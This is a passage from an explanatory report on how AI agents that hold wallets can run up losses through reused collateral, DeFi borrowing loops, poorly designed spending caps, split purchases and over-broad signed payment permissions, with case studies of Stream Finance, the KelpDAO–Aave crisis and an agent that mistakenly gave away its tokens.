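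This is good evidence that dealers in euro repos don't make chains longer just to collect spare cash. It is weaker evidence that long chains are safe, since about 90% of the collateral was government bonds and the data contain no collapse like Lehman's. Alexiou and colleagues and Bank Underground both find that reuse falls when markets are under stress, so the cheap funding tends to disappear when firms most need it. Bank Underground warns that reuse may also lead to more failures to deliver securities on time in stressed markets.

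### What carries over to agents

Suppose the shop has $10,000 in its wallet and ten sub-agents. Each one sees the full balance and orders $10,000 of stock, with payment due on delivery. Each order looks affordable, but the shop owes $100,000. The sub-agents have made the same mistake as the First Brands lenders, who each relied on an asset without knowing who else was relying on it. To prevent this, the owner needs one record of every sub-agent's claims on the $10,000, and each new order has to reduce the amount available to the other sub-agents.

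That record has to be current. Singh describes a trading platform at JP Morgan where repos typically open in the morning and close in the afternoon. The bank's reports record the balance at the end of the day, when it is zero, so they miss all of this borrowing. An agent can make and cancel promises much faster than that, and a nightly check of the shop's books would not show how much the agent had promised at noon.

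The American rule is useful when an agent puts up collateral. Suppose the shop's agent borrows $2,000 and gives the lender $5,000 in stablecoins. If the lender may reuse all of them and then fails, the shop could lose $3,000 even after subtracting its debt. If the contract limits reuse to 140% of the debt, and the lender keeps to it, the shop could lose at most $800. The limit also shrinks as the agent repays. When the debt falls to $1,000, the lender may reuse only $1,400, whereas a fixed limit would still allow $2,800.

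The analogy fails when agents share permissions instead of assets. A broker can pledge each bond only once at a time, because it gives up the bond when it pledges it. An agent that gives a sub-agent permission to spend can keep that permission and also give it to others. Suppose an agent with a $1,000 daily cap gives two sub-agents caps of $900 each, and every sub-agent does the same with 90% of its own cap. The combined cap at each level is then 1.8 times that of the level above, instead of the 0.9 times it would be if each agent could pass on its permission only once. With three levels of sub-agents, all the caps, including the first agent's, add up to $11,872 a day, and the sum grows without limit as levels are added.

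The commitments also differ in how long they last. About 94% of the reuse trades in the European data ran for only a day or so, which lets firms shorten a chain quickly by not renewing them. The shop can't get out of a twelve-month contract that way.

Finally, the companies in a collateral chain are separate and have their own money, so each can absorb some of the loss when another fails. Much of the $344 in the earlier example would also cancel out. Sub-agents that act for the shop have no money, so if they order $100,000 of stock that nobody wants, the shop owes the full amount.

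## What did loops of borrowing in decentralized finance show?

A chain of reused collateral takes several firms, but in decentralized finance (DeFi) a single borrower can build up debt in much the same way by borrowing against an asset, using the loan to buy more of it, and borrowing again. DeFi replaces banks and brokers with smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. An AI agent with a wallet can use these contracts without opening an account.

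### Borrowing from a smart contract

Lenders put a currency, such as the Ethereum blockchain's ether, into a shared pool and earn interest on it. Borrowers deposit collateral and take a loan from the pool. The pool's contract doesn't check borrowers' identity or income, so the collateral has to be worth more than the loan.

The loan-to-value ratio is the share of the collateral's value that a user can borrow. According to *Designing On-Chain Options* (2026), Aave, a large DeFi lender, lends up to 80.5% of the value of ether posted as collateral. If the debt later exceeds 83% of the collateral's value, usually because ether's price has fallen, anyone may liquidate the loan. The liquidator repays some of the debt and receives collateral worth slightly more, such as $107 of ether for $100 repaid. The contract gets its prices from an oracle, a feed that supplies outside data to programs on a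 blockchain.

Liquidation is the lenders' only protection. Nobody at Aave can call in a loan while its collateral is worth enough (Cipolaro, 2026, *The Butterfly Effect Comes to DeFi*). If the collateral is worth less than the debt, the borrower can walk away and leave the lenders with bad debt, the part of a loan that the collateral doesn't cover.

### The shop's agent starts looping

Suppose the shop's agent buys $10,000 of ether, deposits it, borrows 80% of its value in dollar stablecoins, and buys more ether with the loan. It does this five times:

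| Round | New loan | Total ether | Total debt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | – | $10,000 | $0 |
| 1 | $8,000 | $18,000 | $8,000 |
| 2 | $6,400 | $24,400 | $14,400 |
| 3 | $5,120 | $29,520 | $19,520 |
| 4 | $4,096 | $33,616 | $23,616 |
| 5 | $3,277 | $36,893 | $26,893 |

The contract approves all five loans because each is 80% of the ether the agent has just deposited. The totals follow the formula for reused bonds and would approach $50,000 of ether and $40,000 of debt if the agent never stopped.

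If the price of ether falls by 10%, the shop loses $3,689, or about 37% of its $10,000 stake. The debt is now 81% of the collateral, just under the 83% limit. A total fall of 12.2% pushes the debt over that limit. If liquidators then repay the whole debt and collect a 7% bonus, the shop keeps about $3,600. It has lost 64% of its money, and it would not recover that loss if the price rebounded the next day, because it no longer owns the ether.

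The shop can't lose more than its $10,000 this way, because the contract has a claim only on the collateral. With a bank loan, the shop would still owe whatever the sale of the ether didn't cover.

### How forced sales spread

Liquidators often sell the collateral they receive to recover the money they used to repay the loan. If they sell a lot at once, the price falls further, which can push other loans over the limit.

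Suppose many accounts have made the same loop as the shop, some with more rounds and some with fewer. Accounts with more rounds have less room before liquidation. Suppose also that liquidating each group lowers the price by another 2.5% of its original level. Bad news then makes ether fall by 6%:

| Accounts | Liquidated once the price is down | Price is down after their sales |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ten rounds | 5.9% | 8.5% |
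| Eight rounds | 7.4% | 11.0% |
| Six rounds | 10.0% | 13.5% |
| Five rounds (the shop) | 12.2% | 16.0% |
| Four rounds | 15.4% | 18.5% |
| Three rounds | 20.3% | not reached |

A 6% fall has become an 18.5% fall. If the news had lowered the price by only 5.5%, nobody would have had to sell. The shop's account looked safe because it could withstand twice the original fall, but the agent could not tell from that account how many others were close to their limits.

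Real markets are less tidy, but the amount of debt open to liquidation still rises much faster than the price falls. Aave service providers' *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) estimates this amount for loans of stablecoins and other assets on Aave's Ethereum markets. A 20% fall in the price of ether would open about $53 million of debt to liquidation, and a 40% fall would open $605 million, more than eleven times as much. These estimates leave out any further fall in price that the liquidation sales would cause.

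*Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) describes an earlier model that accounts for the difficulty of selling. In that model, a lender with $400 million of debt can run short of collateral within 19 days as market liquidity falls, and sooner if the debt is larger. *Leveraged positions on decentralized lending platforms* (2026) also cites two empirical studies. Tovanich and colleagues traced how losses could pass between lending pools at Compound, a competitor of Aave. Alexander found that looping was common and named liquidation cascades and changing interest rates among its main risks.

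### Stream Finance and Elixir

The shop's loop at least starts with an asset that other people want. Stream Finance looped a token that it issued itself.

Customers gave Stream stablecoins and received xUSD, a token that was supposed to be worth at least a dollar and earn about 18% a year. Aave was paying 4.8% on similar deposits at the time, according to Omelchenko's *How Stream Finance’s Collapse Exposed DeFi’s Looping Yield Bubble*. CoinShares' *The xUSD collapse* explains that Stream deposited xUSD as collateral, borrowed stablecoins against it, used those stablecoins to create more xUSD, and repeated the process. Much of the collateral behind Stream's debts was therefore its own promise to pay.

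A second company, Elixir, took part in the circle and issued its own dollar token, deUSD. On 28 October 2025, Schlag, the pseudonymous head of another DeFi project, Yearn, reported that Elixir was lending to Stream through a private market in which Stream was the only borrower and xUSD was the collateral. Stream was also using borrowed money to create deUSD, and deUSD to obtain more xUSD. By Schlag's count, the same $1.9 million had produced about 14.5 million xUSD, more than seven for every real dollar. Nearly 300 million xUSD appeared in October alone, which Dune, a blockchain data company, attributes largely to this loop.

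Outsiders could see the loans on the blockchain but not everything Stream had invested elsewhere, so their estimates of its finances differed widely. One analyst estimated that about $170 million in assets supported $530 million of borrowing. Schlag guessed that the whole system might have less than ten cents of real collateral per dollar. If the analyst's estimate is right, a loss of $93 million would have wiped out more than half of the assets.

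That was the loss Stream announced on 4 November, a week after its founder had reassured customers by pointing to an insurance fund of more than $10 million. Stream blamed an outside fund manager and gave few details. The day before the announcement, hackers had taken $128 million from Balancer, a DeFi exchange, and users had rushed to withdraw money from any project that might be connected. Dune treats the hack as the cause of Stream's loss, whereas Omelchenko links the hack only to the panic. Stream froze withdrawals, and xUSD fell from $1.26 to as little as $0.16.

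Liquidation should then have started, but it couldn't in one set of markets at Euler, another DeFi lender. There, $107 million of xUSD served as collateral at a price of $1.27 written into the code. Because that price never changed, no loan ever appeared short of collateral. This prevented a wave of forced sales, but lenders were stuck with loans that the borrowers had little reason to repay, while interest on the debt reached 75% a year.

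About $285 million of debt connected to Stream was spread across other lenders and investment funds. Dune calls all of it bad debt, but "money at risk" is a safer description because nobody yet knew how much the lenders would recover. Some of the lenders' customers had never chosen to lend to Stream. Omelchenko cites reports that fund managers had moved deposits into xUSD without clearly disclosing it.

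On 3 November, Elixir announced that it was the only creditor with the right to redeem its xUSD at a full dollar each. The next day, Stream stopped paying anyone. According to Dune, the crisis forced Elixir to halt support for deUSD.

An agent could make the same mistake on a small scale. Suppose one of the shop's sub-agents gives another a $10,000 IOU, and the second counts it as an asset when deciding how much to order. Their combined records would show $20,000, although the shop has only $10,000. The owner should cancel out promises between the shop's agents before counting the money available.

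### KelpDAO and Aave

Aave's crisis in April 2026 began with a theft at another company, but Aave's lending rules determined how much the theft could damage Aave.

Owners of ether can earn interest by staking it, which means locking it up to help run Ethereum. KelpDAO takes staked ether and issues a token called rsETH in return. Borrowers can deposit rsETH, borrow ether, turn it into more rsETH, and repeat, keeping the difference between the staking income and the interest on the loan. Because rsETH usually trades at almost the same price as ether, they face much less risk of liquidation than the shop did.

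That difference is small, so loopers borrow many times their stake. The discussion under the proposal *Add WETH to the rsETH LST E-Mode on Aave Core Instance* (ACI, 2025) includes a calculation for a similar token that earned 2.5% a year. A loop holding 16.83 times the owner's stake would raise the return to 5.68%. But if the interest rate on borrowed ether rose to 8.5%, the same loop would lose more than 90% of the stake in a year, even if the token's price never moved.

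ACI, a group that then coordinated much of Aave's governance, proposed that Aave lend ether worth up to 93% of a borrower's rsETH. It expected this to attract as much as $1 billion of new deposits. LlamaRisk, a firm that advises Aave on risk, saw "minimal incremental risk". Another adviser, Chaos Labs, noted that rsETH had not strayed more than 0.4% from its expected price in the past year. The change took effect in January 2026. According to Cipolaro, two competing lenders, SparkLend and Fluid, allowed only 72% and 75%, and before Aave made the change, nobody assessed the system that moved rsETH between blockchains.

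On 18 April, a thief obtained 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million at the usual price, which left copies of the token on other blockchains mostly unbacked. The thief deposited 89,567 of the stolen tokens at Aave and borrowed ether worth about $191 million. The oracle still reported the usual price, so Aave's rules allowed the loans. Aave began to freeze rsETH about half an hour after the thief finished borrowing.

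How much a lower ratio would have helped depends on who would have borne the loss. Aave service providers considered two possibilities. If Kelp spread the loss over all rsETH, every token would lose about 15% of its value, and $100 of collateral would be worth about $85, enough to cover a $75 loan but not a $93 one. If only the copies on other blockchains lost value, they would be worth about 26% of the usual price, and $100 of collateral would be worth about $26, far too little to cover even a $72 loan.

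Aave service providers estimated the bad debt at $123.7 million in the first case and $230.1 million in the second. Sharing the loss produces less bad debt because each borrower's stake absorbs part of the loss. Russo (2026) had given an early range of $177 million to $236 million in *Kelp DAO Loses $293M in Bridge Exploit*.

By the next morning, lenders had withdrawn $5.4 billion of ether without waiting to find out which figure was right. Withdrawals of all currencies reached $10 billion within 48 hours. Lenders who left early got everything back, but the rest could not withdraw because borrowers held all the ether in the pool. The panic also affected people with no connection to rsETH. Interest on the two main dollar stablecoins rose from about 3.5% to 14%, because Aave's formula raises the rate as a pool runs out of money.

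The empty pool also made liquidation less attractive, because a liquidator who seized ether would have received a claim on the pool instead of ether that could be sold. Aave lowered the interest on ether to keep ordinary loopers from losing money quickly. This was a sensible emergency measure, but it also gave borrowers less reason to repay, which would have let lenders withdraw.

### The rescue

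Other DeFi companies paid for much of the repair. On 23 April, Aave launched a joint fund, DeFi United, to replace the missing backing. An Aave proposal on the voting site Goverland (2026) estimated that the companies involved had recovered, or could recover, about 54% of the shortfall, leaving 75,081 ether for the fund to cover. By early May, contributions exceeded $320 million, according to ForkLog (2026). The largest came from the blockchain Arbitrum, which had frozen 30,766 of the stolen ether, but a New York court temporarily barred it from handing them over.

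Because the oracle still showed the thief's loans as fully backed by collateral, Aave's token holders had to vote to change the reported price temporarily before anyone could liquidate the loans. The liquidation took place on 6 May, according to The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions* (2026). On 25 May, Kelp announced the last transfer, which brought the restored total to about 116,000 rsETH, according to DigitalMoneyBox's *Kelp DAO Restores 116K rsETH as Aave Confirms Full Recovery* (2026). Ether lenders could withdraw again by the end of the month, although Aave Labs' *AL Development Update* (2026) notes that rsETH stayed frozen as a precaution.

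The rescue replaced the backing before the losses in either bad-debt estimate could occur. That was good for Aave's lenders, but it's poor evidence that the lending rules were safe. Aave's insurance for ether was worth about $57 million and covered only its main Ethereum market, and most of the people who had funded it were already trying to withdraw their money. The lenders depended on donations from companies that also wanted DeFi to survive, and a shop whose agent had borrowed too much couldn't expect that kind of help.

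### Limits on a whole pool

The loan-to-value ratio applies to each account separately. DeFi lending platforms also set limits on all borrowers combined. A supply cap limits how much of an asset they can deposit as collateral, and a debt ceiling limits how much they can borrow against it. A platform can also create isolated markets, with a separate pool of money for each kind of collateral, so that bad debt in one pool doesn't fall on lenders in another.

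Aave's supply cap for rsETH was too high to matter. In November 2025 the cap on the main market was $1.47 billion, and borrowers had used about a third of it. The unused part was more than three times the value of the tokens later stolen. ACI's proposal left the debt ceiling blank.

The cap was also far larger than the amount anyone could sell quickly. Chaos Labs calculated that traders could exchange only about $13.5 million of rsETH for ether before the price fell by 5%. Liquidators could normally recover more than this, because holders can also redeem rsETH with Kelp. But Kelp suspended the token during the crisis, when liquidators would have needed to redeem it. Aave could have set the cap near $13.5 million, but that would have closed the market to almost all borrowers, who had already deposited $494 million.

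Caps also tend to change. LlamaRisk's *Monthly Community Update* (2026) lists thirteen sets of cap changes on Aave in May 2026, right after the crisis. Some changes lowered caps, but six of the sets only raised them. Each increase may be reasonable when demand nears the cap, but a cap that always rises with demand doesn't limit the total. The shop's daily limit of 10% of its balance has a similar problem.

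Isolated markets did better in April. Morpho, which uses them, had about $1 million at risk from rsETH, compared with roughly $196 million at Aave. Isolation was only part of the reason. Blockworks' *The Kelp Contagion* explains that lenders at Morpho could choose which collateral to accept, and they demanded much higher interest to finance loops, so there were fewer loops to begin with. At Aave, everyone who lent ether automatically helped to finance loans against rsETH.

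In the Stream case, isolation helped much less. Morpho's markets were just as separate in November 2025, and so were many others that accepted xUSD. But fund managers had put their customers' money into several of these markets, and Stream could borrow in one after another. A cap at each lender doesn't limit a borrower's total debt, just as a separate cap for each sub-agent doesn't limit the shop's total spending.

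Aave is now considering a stricter approach, in which its main market would stop accepting several riskier kinds of collateral. LlamaRisk proposed this in November 2026, according to Basis Desk's *Aave V3 Core Proposes Freezing $1.33B in Long-Tail Collateral* (2026). These kinds of collateral backed $1.03 billion of debt, of which $862 million came almost entirely from loops with two tokens, rsETH and osETH. New loans of this kind would move to a newer version of Aave, which has separate caps and charges more interest for riskier collateral.

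The freeze would leave existing loans in place, and some of these are backed by collateral worth only slightly more than the debt. EconoTimes' *LlamaRisk Proposes Aave Freezes Affecting $538.6 Million in Collateral* (2026) reports that osETH worth $279.4 million backed $256.6 million of debt. Taken together, these borrowers hold osETH worth about twelve times their own stake, and a fall of just over 8% in osETH relative to ether would eliminate that stake. The founder of the company behind osETH has asked for a separate vote on the token.

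### Many agents with similar rules

Aave's contracts worked as designed throughout April, as Aave service providers stress. They checked each loan against the ratio and each deposit against the cap, and every check passed. The trouble came from factors outside any single account, such as how many lenders wanted to withdraw at once and how many other loops depended on the same token.

Agents could create the same problem for each other. Suppose several hundred shops use the same agent software, and each agent has looped $10,000 into $36,900 of rsETH. Each is instructed to sell everything if the price drops by 2%, which is a sensible precaution for a single shop. But about 370 of these agents hold $13.5 million in total, enough to push the price down by 5% if they all sell on the same afternoon. Agents instructed to sell at a 4% drop would then have to sell too. A few hundred agents would make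 little difference in a much larger market, such as the one for ether itself.

Giving the agents different rules would help only if the rules were far enough apart. The accounts in the cascade example had different limits, but each group's sales lowered the price enough to reach the next group's limit. Agents built on similar models may also react alike, as Mao and colleagues warned. A rule for getting out early can also be harmful. At Aave, each lender had good reason to withdraw, and together they emptied the pool. Software that watches the pool all night could empty it faster than people who read about the theft the next morning.

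So far this argument rests only on the mechanism. The accounts of Stream and Aave don't attribute either crisis to AI agents, and they include no measurement of how similarly agents would behave in one. People and ordinary trading programs can cause a cascade without language models.

A shop owner can't limit what other people's agents do, but can choose a limit for their own agent by assuming that others will have to sell at the same time. In the cascade example, the shop's agent could have borrowed for five rounds and easily survived the original 6% fall. To survive the 18.5% fall that followed, it would have had to stop after three.

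## What does a spending cap bound, and what does it miss?

A shop that never borrows avoids the borrowing loops of decentralized finance, but its owner still has to limit what the agent pays out, usually with a spending cap. Two caps of $1,000 can allow very different totals, depending on when the count resets and whether the software subtracts income from it. Neither cap covers what the shop has promised but not yet paid, so the figures below exclude those promises.

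### The largest total under each type of cap

A cap on single payments doesn't limit the total unless the owner also limits the number of payments. An AP2 mandate that the agent may use twelve times, for up to $200 each time, limits the total to $2,400. The shop's $200 cap by itself would let the agent make any number of payments of up to $200.

A daily cap limits total spending only if it has an end date. A lifetime cap needs no end date because it never resets. A prepaid balance works like a lifetime cap as long as the account has no credit line and nobody adds money to it.

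| Type of cap | Largest total | The shop over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Per payment | Cap × number of payments | No limit, because there is no count |
| Per day | Cap × number of days | $30,000 at $1,000 a day |
| Steadily refilling allowance | Full allowance + refill rate × time | $31,000 if $1,000 refills at $1,000 a day |
| Lifetime | The cap | $10,000 if the cap is $10,000 |
| Prepaid balance without credit | Starting balance + everything added later | $10,000 plus deposits and reinvested income |

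When several caps apply, the agent can't spend more than the lowest total that any of them allows. For the shop, the wallet sets that limit when sales are poor, and the daily cap sets it when sales are good.

### Spending around midnight

A daily cap usually resets at midnight. The shop's agent could make five $200 payments at 11:55 p.m. and five more at 12:05 a.m., spending $2,000 in ten minutes without breaking the $1,000 cap on either day. A monthly cap has the same weakness. If the owner allowed $30,000 a month, the agent could spend $60,000 around midnight on the last day of the month.

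A rolling window prevents this by counting everything the agent has paid in the previous 24 hours. At 12:05 a.m. the count would still include the earlier $1,000, and the agent would have to wait until 11:55 that night to pay again. The software has to store the time and size of every recent payment, whereas a fixed window needs only one running total. A rolling window also doesn't reduce the long-run total, since both versions allow about $30,000 over a month.

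The third option is an allowance that refills steadily up to a maximum. If the maximum is $1,000 and the allowance refills at about $42 an hour, the agent can spend $1,000 at once and another $1,000 over the next 24 hours. To keep spending within $1,000 in every 24-hour period, the maximum plus one day's refill must not exceed $1,000. A $200 maximum with a refill of $800 a day meets that condition. The agent would then have to wait six hours after a $200 order before placing another of that size, and it could spend only $800 a day on average. Those limits are reasonable for a shop that restocks regularly, but not for one that needs to buy a lot in the week before Christmas.

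### Should income raise the cap?

A gross cap counts every payment. A net cap counts payments minus income, so each sale makes room for more spending.

Let P be the total the agent has paid and I the total it has earned. A gross cap of G requires P ≤ G. A net cap of N requires P − I ≤ N, or P ≤ N + I. A prepaid wallet that starts with N and receives all the agent's income imposes the same net cap, because its balance, N + I − P, can't fall below zero. An owner who puts $10,000 in a wallet and lets the agent reinvest has therefore set a net cap of $10,000, perhaps without meaning to.

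The difference is large when the agent does well. Suppose an agent with no daily cap spends its whole balance every week and gets back 5% more. Under the net cap, it pays out about $2.3 million over a year and ends the year with $126,000. If it then wastes everything, P − I is exactly $10,000, so the agent has kept to its cap. The owner is $126,000 poorer than the day before, though only $10,000 of that was the original money.

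A gross cap of $50,000 would stop the same agent in its fifth week. This is inconvenient because the agent has been making money and the owner has to raise the cap to let it continue. But the interruption gives the owner a reason to check how the shop is doing before the agent has $126,000 to lose.

A net cap also depends on what the software counts as income. A $5,000 loan adds $5,000 to the wallet, but the shop has to pay it back. If the software counts the loan as income, the agent can raise its own cap by borrowing. The shop may also have to give back money from a sale, because a customer can return the goods or dispute the card charge after the agent has spent the money. The safest rule is to count only income from sales, and only once the customer can no longer get the money back.

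### Caps that follow the balance

A daily cap of 10% of the balance rises as the shop grows and falls as it loses money. If the agent starts with $10,000 and wastes as much as it can for a week, it loses $5,217 under the 10% cap and $7,000 under the fixed cap of $1,000 a day. If it starts with $126,000, it loses about $66,000 under the 10% cap but still only $7,000 under the fixed cap.

The owner can combine a percentage cap with a fixed one by allowing 10% of the balance or $1,000, whichever is less. The cap is then $1,000, but it shrinks with the balance once the balance falls below $10,000.

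### Moving profits out of reach

Owners can limit how much a reinvesting agent could lose if they regularly move profits to an account it can't use. If the shop earns 5% a week and the owner takes out everything above $10,000 every Friday, the owner collects $500 a week and has $26,000 after a year. If the agent then loses the whole $10,000, the owner is still $16,000 ahead, whereas without the transfers the owner would have lost the profits too.

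Regular transfers slow growth. If nothing goes wrong, the owner has $36,000 after a year with transfers, instead of $126,000 without them. At a more ordinary return of 1% a week, the owner has $15,200 instead of about $16,800. For most shops, regular transfers therefore provide protection at little cost.

The transfers work less well if the agent spends its cash on stock before Friday, because the shop's profits are then held as stock and there is little money to transfer. The owner can avoid this by having the payment company divide each sale as it comes in, for example by sending $5 of every $105 to the owner and the rest to the agent. Money should also move only from the agent to the owner. An owner who tops the wallet back up to $10,000 after every bad week could lose $520,000 in a year.

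The following table compares these controls for the shop, assuming that it keeps selling and that the agent's next payments are worthless.

| Control | Does it limit total payments? | Cash the agent could lose from now on |
|---|---|---|
| $200 per payment | No | The whole balance |
| $1,000 a day, with a one-year end date | Yes, to $365,000 | Up to $2,000 around midnight, and the whole balance if nobody stops it in time |
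| $50,000 in total, gross | Yes, to $50,000 | The balance or the unused part of the cap, whichever is smaller |
| $10,000 in total, net | No | The whole balance, including past profits |
| Prepaid $10,000, income kept separate | Yes, to $10,000 | What is left of the $10,000 |
| Prepaid $10,000, profits moved out weekly | No | $10,000 plus income since the last transfer |

An owner needs two controls, such as weekly transfers and a gross cap, to limit both total payments and possible loss while still letting the agent reinvest.

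### The agent that gave away $441,000

An agent's wallet can grow without its owner adding money. In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in cryptocurrency and told it to make no mistakes. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that Pash built the agent with OpenClaw and preferred to shape its personality and motivations rather than tell it what not to do. Strangers soon created a cryptocurrency named after Lobstar Wilde and gave the agent 5% of all the tokens.

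The agent often gave away small amounts of these tokens. When a user asked for help with an uncle's medical bill, it tried to send about $300 worth but sent its entire holding, roughly 53 million tokens with a market value of about $441,000. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) lists the case as an example of the danger of irreversible blockchain transfers.

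Pash later explained that the agent's previous session had crashed. After a restart, it still had its written notes but had lost track of what was in its wallet. It bought a few tokens to give away, checked the balance, assumed it had just bought all the tokens it saw, and sent them all.

A cap of $500 per payment would have stopped the transfer, because it doesn't depend on the agent knowing its own balance. Pash's deposit didn't limit the loss, since the gift was worth almost nine times as much. A cap in only one currency might not have worked, because the agent was sending a different token from the one Pash had deposited. The cap has to cover everything in the wallet, so the software needs a price for each asset. That price can be far from what a sale brings in. The recipient sold all the tokens within about fifteen minutes and reportedly got only around $40,000, though even that was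 eighty times the cap.

### How people split purchases

A cap on each payment works well against a single huge mistake, but not against a large purchase split into smaller ones. The United States government has looked for split purchases among its own employees for years.

Many federal employees have purchase cards for small purchases, usually up to $10,000 for goods. *Review of the Internal Revenue Service's Purchase Card Violations Report* (2025), by TIGTA, the inspector general for the IRS, defines a split purchase as a series of purchases from one seller on one day that together exceed the cardholder's limit. Between October 2024 and March 2025, IRS employees made 13,741 card purchases, and the IRS confirmed two cases of splitting.

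The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has a much larger program. The VA inspector general's *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (2024) searched 6.5 million transactions for days on which someone had charged more than $10,000 to one card. It found 12,144 possible split purchases worth over $188 million, which made up 0.73% of transactions but 3.43% of spending. On average, each consisted of about four payments of $4,000.

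The VA's figure is a count of suspicious patterns, and nobody examined the individual transactions. It includes any cardholder who bought two unrelated things for $6,000 each on the same day. The inspector general rated the risk from split purchases as low. The two figures therefore don't show that splitting is common at the VA and rare at the IRS.

The VA's search also misses purchases that employees split across days or cards. FEDweek describes a Commerce Department manager who told five employees to divide monthly telecommunications bills among their cards. To find such splits, an auditor would have to add up the payments to the same company across all the cards.

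A buyer can split purchases without intending to cheat. *Review of Potential Misuse of Purchase Cards* reports that VA employees made 18 split purchases, worth about $73,000, when they kept ordering restroom supplies from a company as if its expired contract were still in force. An agent could do something similar by placing a separate order for each product on a long shopping list.

Supervisors can catch some purchases that are split to stay under a limit if they look. At one VA medical center, investigators found 37 split purchases in a sample of 130, according to FEDweek. In one case, an employee spent about $2,900 on 16 hospital bed cables, just under the $3,000 limit, and made another purchase 22 minutes later. The investigators blamed inadequate monitoring by the officials who approved the purchases. They estimated that about 100 of the center's 5,100 purchases were improper. That share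 is much lower than the sample's, so the sample probably overrepresented suspicious purchases.

VA OIG's *Spot and Report Purchase Card Fraud* (2025) tells staff to watch for frequent purchases at or just below the limit. An owner could look for the same pattern in an agent's records. The audits are good evidence that people work around limits on single purchases, but they don't show how often agents would. If the shop's agent splits a $1,200 order into six payments of $200, the daily cap blocks the sixth, unless the agent waits until after midnight.

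### Caps that companies offered in 2026

By 2026 several companies sold these caps ready-made. Most enforce them outside the agent, so a confused or manipulated model can't change them.

Fireblocks, a company that stores and transfers digital assets for businesses, keeps the private keys and signs the agent's x402 payments. Its customers can set a maximum per payment and per hour or day, restrict the recipients, and require a person to approve large payments. The agent's own code contains no spending limit, though it can check whether the wallet holds enough money. Fireblocks warns that this check is not a cap, since an agent with a full wallet will pay whatever the seller asks. The company also recommends requiring two people to approve any change to the rules.

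Fireblocks calls the wallet's balance "a hard ceiling" on what the agent can ever spend. But the balance limits spending only until the next deposit, and Fireblocks also advises customers to refill the wallet on a schedule. An owner who refills it to $500 every week can lose at most $500 between refills, but up to $26,000 over a year.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, instead ties the cap to a session. According to AWS's *Create a payment session*, the customer can set a maximum amount, and AWS refuses further payments once the agent has spent it or the session has expired. AWS requires every session to expire after 15 to 480 minutes, but the spending limit is optional.

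AWS's AgentCore Payments, generally available since 18 August 2026, caps what an agent can spend in each session, not over the agent's lifetime. In one of AWS's examples, the agent can spend up to $100 in a one-hour session. If the owner's software opens a new session with the same cap every hour, the agent can spend $2,400 a day. NCFA's *AWS AgentCore Payments Brings Spending Controls To AI Agents* (2026) notes that AWS checks the budget but doesn't hold the money. The wallet is provided by Coinbase or by Privy, which Stripe owns.

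The service also supports purchases priced by use. The agent approves a maximum, and the seller charges for what the agent used. An owner calculating the worst case has to count the maximum. Fireblocks advises customers to prefer exact-amount payments if they can't trust the website or the text the agent has read.

Stripe caps an agent's spending through a virtual card. *Issuing for agents* gives an example with limits of $100 per purchase and $1,000 a month, and Stripe checks each purchase as the agent makes it. If several limits apply, the strictest one counts. The cap applies to the amount Stripe approves, and Stripe warns that sellers can later add tips and fees that push the total over the limit.

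Some Stripe cards run on credit, so no prepaid balance limits the loss. For these, Stripe sets an "exposure limit" on the customer's whole card program, which the customer has to ask Stripe to raise. The limit applies only to spending on the cards, so a contract that the agent signs without using a card doesn't count toward it.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, lets customers limit what they spend on running AI models. Its *Control AI costs with spend limits* (2026) gives the example of a daily limit of $200 for each user and $10,000 for all users together. Fifty users who each spent their full $200 would reach the overall limit. Customers can choose fixed or rolling time windows. The limits work only for models whose price Cloudflare knows.

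Cloudflare (2026) lets customers choose what happens at the limit. By default, the software blocks further requests, but it can send them to a cheaper model instead. This keeps people working, but spending continues past the cap. The standard version also relies on the customer's application to identify the user behind each request. If the application gives the wrong name, the request is charged to the wrong budget, so Cloudflare was testing a version that verifies users' identities itself.

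AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends separate budgets for each step, task and day, with a check before every call to a model or tool. The smallest budget catches a single runaway loop, while the daily one catches an agent that spends a little too much on every task. AWS also suggests slowing agents down as they approach a limit, which gives the owner more time to notice a problem, but only the final cutoff caps total spending.

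### Permissions that allow more than they show

Even a correct cap fails if the agent can sign something that lets others take money later. On a blockchain, the wallet often signs a permission that someone else submits to a smart contract, whose code determines what the permission allows.

*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi et al., 2026) gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to pay a coffee seller at most $25 by Friday. The wallet receives a permission with the seller's address, an amount of exactly 25 USDC (a dollar stablecoin) and a Friday deadline, all of which match the customer's instructions.

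But Friday is only the deadline for submitting the permission. Once submitted, the permission becomes a standing authorization, which can be used later or repeatedly to take money and never expires. It also lets the seller move the money without requiring that the seller receive it, so a thief who steals the seller's key a month later could send the $25 to any address.

You et al. therefore examine what they call authority closure, the set of all sequences of payments that anyone holding the signed permission could cause. A permission is safe only if every such sequence keeps to the customer's mandate. The payments must go to an approved recipient, in the right currency and on the right blockchain, within the permitted dates, and their sum must not exceed the cap. The limit on the sum matters when payments repeat, because an allowance of $25 a day over a seven-day mandate permits $175, which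 is too much if the customer approved $25 in total.

The researchers generated 2,130 signed permissions of 13 kinds, some correct and some with deliberate faults. They ran 62,979 small programs that tried to misuse the permissions, using copies of the smart contracts on a test system. In 1,680 cases, at least one program made a payment that the mandate didn't allow. The researchers then tested which of these unsafe permissions would get past various checks:

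| Check | Unsafe permissions accepted |
|---|---:|
| Compare the recipient, amount, currency and blockchain with the mandate | 570 of 1,680 |
| The same, and also compare the expiry date | 295 of 1,680 |
| Apply a wallet policy with a list of approved addresses | 646 of 1,680 |
| Simulate the expected payment | 840 of 1,680 |
| Simulate it and look for remaining permissions | 630 of 1,680 |
| Compare all fields and accept only kinds of permission that can be safe | 175 of 1,680 |
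| Compare an x402 payment with honest terms | 120 of 780 |
| Compare an x402 payment with terms the seller wrote | 690 of 780 |
| Compute everything the permission allows | 0 of 1,680 |

Comparing the fields shows only that the permission contains the right information, and simulation shows only that one particular payment would be fine. A standing authorization moves no money when the wallet signs it, so it can look harmless in a simulation. The x402 check compares the payment with the seller's terms, so it is little help if the seller asks for the wrong amount.

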